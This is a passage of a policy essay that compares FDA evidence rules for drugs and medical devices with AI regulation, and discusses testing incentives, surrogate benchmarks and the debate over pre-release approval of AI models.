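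In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimate that accelerated approvals gave patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, about 76,000 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022. Three approvals accounted for more than two thirds of this gain, and more than half the patients took a drug for a use with no demonstrated survival benefit. The extra cost to Medicare averaged about $263,000 per year of life gained.

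Budish and colleagues' result also implies that an accepted surrogate endpoint attracts research because it is quick to measure, even if it is inaccurate. Doctors had good evidence that remission in leukaemia predicts survival, but the link between tumour shrinkage and survival is weaker in many other cancers.

Regulators can limit the damage by insisting on confirmatory trials. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs that later won regular approval took a median of 2.8 years to do so if their confirmatory trial was already under way at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it was not. Some of that difference is just because those trials started earlier. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to require companies to begin these trials before accelerated approval.

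### Moving devices to a lower class

Medical devices allow a more direct test of legal categories, because the FDA sometimes moves a type of device from one risk class to another. Under a 1976 law, Class III devices carry the highest risk and usually need clinical evidence and FDA approval. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show only that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers of Class I devices generally just register their facilities. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) cites a survey of mostly young companies in which the average cost of meeting the FDA's requirements was $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II.

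Rogers studied 12 types of device, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. He compared them with device types that had similar earlier records, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA reclassified later. In the decade before the change, the reclassified devices followed much the same trend as the types with similar earlier records.

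After the change, patents and new device submissions rose by between 140 and 337 per cent, depending on the measure and the comparison. The typical device type started with about eight patents a year, so even the lowest estimate means about eleven more a year. Submissions jumped at once, probably because companies already had products ready or on sale in Europe. Patents rose gradually, which suggests that companies had begun new research. Smaller and less experienced companies accounted for the largest increases.

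The result might not hold for a random Class III device, because the sample had only twelve device types and the FDA had chosen them because they seemed relatively safe. Rogers also studied moves from Class II to Class I, which affected many more device types. For these, patents rose by 62 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant in his preferred comparison.

#### Safety after deregulation

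Surprisingly, reports of serious injuries and deaths fell after the move to Class I, and more patents mentioned safety features. Rogers attributes this mainly to legal liability. Manufacturers that had met the Class II requirements could use this as a defence when injured patients sued, and they lost that defence when the requirements were removed. Injuries fell most for devices made by large companies, which have more to lose in court because they cannot easily escape a large claim through bankruptcy.

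The result on safety patents is weaker than it looks because Rogers recorded only whether a device type had at least one patent that year that mentioned safety. That becomes more likely when companies file more patents of any kind. If 2 per cent of patents mention safety, a device type with 19 patents a year would have at least one such patent in 32 per cent of years, and one with 31 would have one in 47 per cent, even though companies had not become more interested in safety.

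Rogers found a rise in serious injuries when devices moved from Class III to Class II, but it was not statistically significant. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier version of Rogers's paper, describes these injury results as mixed and somewhat noisy.

Lighter rules can also deprive doctors of useful information. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American device rules with Europe's, which required less testing, and found that the American tests gave doctors and hospitals valuable information. In their model, American policy was close to optimal, while Europe would have benefited from more testing. Rogers's results are compatible with this because he studied established devices whose faults manufacturers already understood.

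#### The cost of going first

A company that invents a new kind of device must also seek approval before anyone knows what the FDA will accept as proof. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compares the first device in each new category with the next one, using approvals from 1977 to 2007. The first spent 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer in the approval process. Stern estimates that such a delay costs at least 7 per cent of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market.

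Approval became faster when the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, while the novelty of the technology had little to do with the delay. According to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, Stern estimated that guidelines saved 6.6 months for drug-releasing stents, 5.5 for other stents, 4.9 for catheters that treat irregular heartbeats and 2.8 for heart valves. Small companies were less likely to be first in a category, perhaps because they could less easily afford to wait.

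A demanding standard of proof raises the cost of research, as Rogers found, and an unclear standard adds a further cost that falls mostly on whoever first tries to meet it. Makers of hiring software are in a similar position while they wait for the AI Act's technical standards.

### Ageing, a use without a category

The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease or use, called an indication. Ageing is not an established indication, although it raises the risk of cancer, heart disease and dementia. At a meeting described in the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Affecting the Aging Trajectory Public Meeting Summary* (2026), the FDA official Steven Kozlowski said that no treatment is approved for ageing. No biological marker of ageing has qualified as a surrogate endpoint either. To show that its drug slows ageing, a company would therefore have to wait for people to fall ill or die.

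Researchers designed the TAME trial (Targeting Aging with Metformin) to gather evidence about ageing through diseases the FDA already recognises. The trial would give metformin, a cheap diabetes drug in use for decades, to people who are not yet seriously ill and record how long they avoid a group of age-related diseases and death. The organisers took the plan to the FDA in 2015 and received encouragement.

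The trial has still not started. The organisers' status page, AFAR's *The TAME Trial*, lists the design as ready, but donors, 3,000 participants aged 65 to 79 and an indication for ageing as still needed. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's July 2026 meeting summary calls the trial "previously proposed". MedPath's *A Cheap Drug May Slow Down Aging* puts the cost of the six-year study at $45–70 million, of which the US National Institute on Aging has allocated about $5 million.

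The missing indication is only part of the explanation. Metformin has no patent protection, so even if ageing were a formal indication, a company that paid for the trial would see competitors sell the same pills. A patented drug would show the effect of the missing category more clearly, but a company with such a drug can usually seek approval for one disease of old age instead. The research may then go ahead in patients who already have that disease, without testing whether the drug slows ageing in general.

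### Where AI law differs

All of this evidence concerns companies that needed permission to sell something. The FDA rewards good evidence with the right to sell, often along with years of protection from competitors. A developer that carefully tests its model for harmful manipulation gains only a lower risk of a fine and perhaps a better reputation. The estimate that orphan status raised new trials by about two thirds therefore does not carry over to the AI Act, which offers no comparable reward.

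Drug research also differs from AI research because a drug trial develops the product and tests it at the same time, so more drug development means more trials. AI companies can build a more capable model without learning much about its dangers. Rogers's results imply that lighter rules might produce more AI products, but they are weak evidence on whether companies would do more safety research. His liability result is more relevant to that question. It would apply best to everyday harms, such as a biased hiring tool, where an injured person can identify the company and sue. After a biological attack, lawyers might struggle to prove which model helped, and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

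#### Approval or disclosure

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, whereas the EU's AI Office does not approve models before release and SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish what they do. This difference affects the quality of tests as well as their number. A drug company needs its trial to find an effect, so a small or careless trial is likely to hurt the company. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities hopes to find none, and a weak test is more likely to miss them.

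Suppose a model raises the share of amateurs who complete a dangerous laboratory task from 10 to 20 per cent. A study with 200 people in each group would detect the difference about four times in five. A study with 20 in each group would usually miss it, and the developer could report that it had found no significant increase in risk. Drug companies have the same temptation to run small studies when they look for side effects. A regulator with the power to refuse approval can reject the small study as inadequate, but a rule that only requires publication leaves this judgement to readers.

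This is one of the better arguments for approving AI models before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed scheme, based mainly on how the US aviation authority certifies aircraft, in which a developer could not sell a model until experiments had demonstrated its safety to a regulator. The AI Now Institute argues similarly in *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* that approval would make companies examine their systems before the public uses them. It also warns of "check-box certification" and of companies gaining too much influence over the regulator. Olaparib and the conversions of accelerated approvals partly support that worry, because the FDA still accepts weak evidence at times despite having more experience and authority than any AI regulator.

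#### Who pays for the tests

Drug and device companies pay for most of the evidence about their products because they expect to recover the money from sales. AI developers also pay for their own tests, and the AI Office buys a few more. Taking one Class III device through the FDA costs, on average, several times the Office's whole €9.08 million tender.

Budish and colleagues found that companies left the longest trials to public funders. AI research could develop the same gap, less because of patents than because models have a short commercial life, which *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* puts at 10 to 15 months. A three-year study of how a chatbot changes its users' political beliefs would end after the company had replaced the chatbot. Developers therefore have little commercial reason to fund research on slow harms, even if a law lists those harms, so governments or philanthropists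 would probably have to fund it.

#### How settled the measurements are

AI evaluators have few outcomes as clear as five-year survival is in medicine, and most of their tests are surrogates. A high score on biology questions, for example, stands in for the ability to help someone make a weapon. A human uplift study measures that ability more directly, but it takes longer and costs more. If regulators accepted the question set as sufficient, companies would probably run many more question-based tests, as drug companies did with tumour shrinkage, and might learn little about the actual danger.

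Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that mandatory review should begin with cybersecurity, because a model either exploits a software vulnerability or fails to. It describes tests for biological weapons and self-harm as far more contested. Loss of control may be the hardest risk to measure. The six popular benchmarks compared with the Code had no questions on evading human oversight, and, as with ageing, researchers have no accepted early measure for it. But the Code lists loss of control, so companies must work on it anyway, and a regulator might speed up that work by publishing clear guidelines, as the FDA did for stents.

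The FDA has faced this difficulty with AI. It authorises medical devices that use AI, most of them narrow systems that its reviewers can still assess. It had authorised no device based on generative AI when *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* appeared in April 2026. The paper cites this as a sign that the agency may lack the tools to evaluate such devices. Companies may also have avoided applying, for instance by selling chatbots for general use without making medical claims.

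#### How quickly the categories date

The three trial phases and the three device classes have lasted for decades, long enough for companies and universities to train people and build departments around them. AI categories lack this stability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI law, in force or in draft, relied on the assumption that capabilities grow mainly through larger initial training runs, and that events had undermined this assumption before most of the rules applied.

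Named harms should last longer than compute thresholds, since people will worry about biological weapons whatever the training method, but the tests for those harms may not. If a developer builds its testing around one benchmark, every new model could get full marks within a year or two. This weakens the comparison with Carpenter's history, in which the FDA's terms became habits because they stayed the same. It also gives AI regulators a reason to specify what a test must be able to detect and let researchers replace the test.

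### The argument over an FDA for AI

Proposals for an AI agency modelled on the FDA date back to at least 2017 and have attracted some unexpected supporters. The AI Now Institute lists among them OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told the US Senate that he would create an agency to license the most capable systems. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, said that new models might need to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The executive order that followed in June ruled this out, stating that it authorised no mandatory licensing. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system in October (Shibu, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026).

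Opponents point to the harm delay can do. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses the example of beta blockers, heart drugs that the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after Europeans could get them. It did not approve them for high blood pressure until 1978. Officials take the blame for a dangerous drug but rarely for patients who die while waiting for a good one, so they tend to be too cautious. The article also contrasts the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months a model lasts. This exaggerates the difference, because discovery and trials take up most of those years, and the FDA's own review normally takes less than one. The objection still holds, though, because even a ten-month review would use up most of a model's commercial life.

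Requiring approval may also favour large companies. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, expects mandatory vetting to harm competition and innovation while adding little security. Rogers's and Stern's findings on small device makers support the claim about competition and innovation. However, the developers of the most capable models are already rich, and a law could exempt smaller developers, as SB 53 largely does with its revenue threshold.

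The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) focuses mainly on the effect on research. It predicts that laboratories would compete "less on technical merit and more on regulatory positioning" and that foreign developers would keep releasing models that anyone can download. The Cato Institute (2026) expects officials to use an approval system to punish companies they dislike. The Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic in June shows that officials can block a model without a formal approval system, so not having one gives companies limited protection. Clear published criteria might offer more, because a company could then show that it had met them.

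Just Security's proposal to begin with cybersecurity avoids several of these objections, because the test is relatively objective and leaves officials less room for favouritism. It might also pull safety research further towards cyberattacks. If companies respond to an accepted test as they did for blood cancers, a mandatory cyber review would draw evaluators to the risk for which evaluations already have the most buyers, and research on harder questions such as loss of control would have to compete for the same people. The June order also has the National Security Agency design the cyber tests and makes the process classified, so academics could not build on them, just as they cannot build on the AI Office's private tests.
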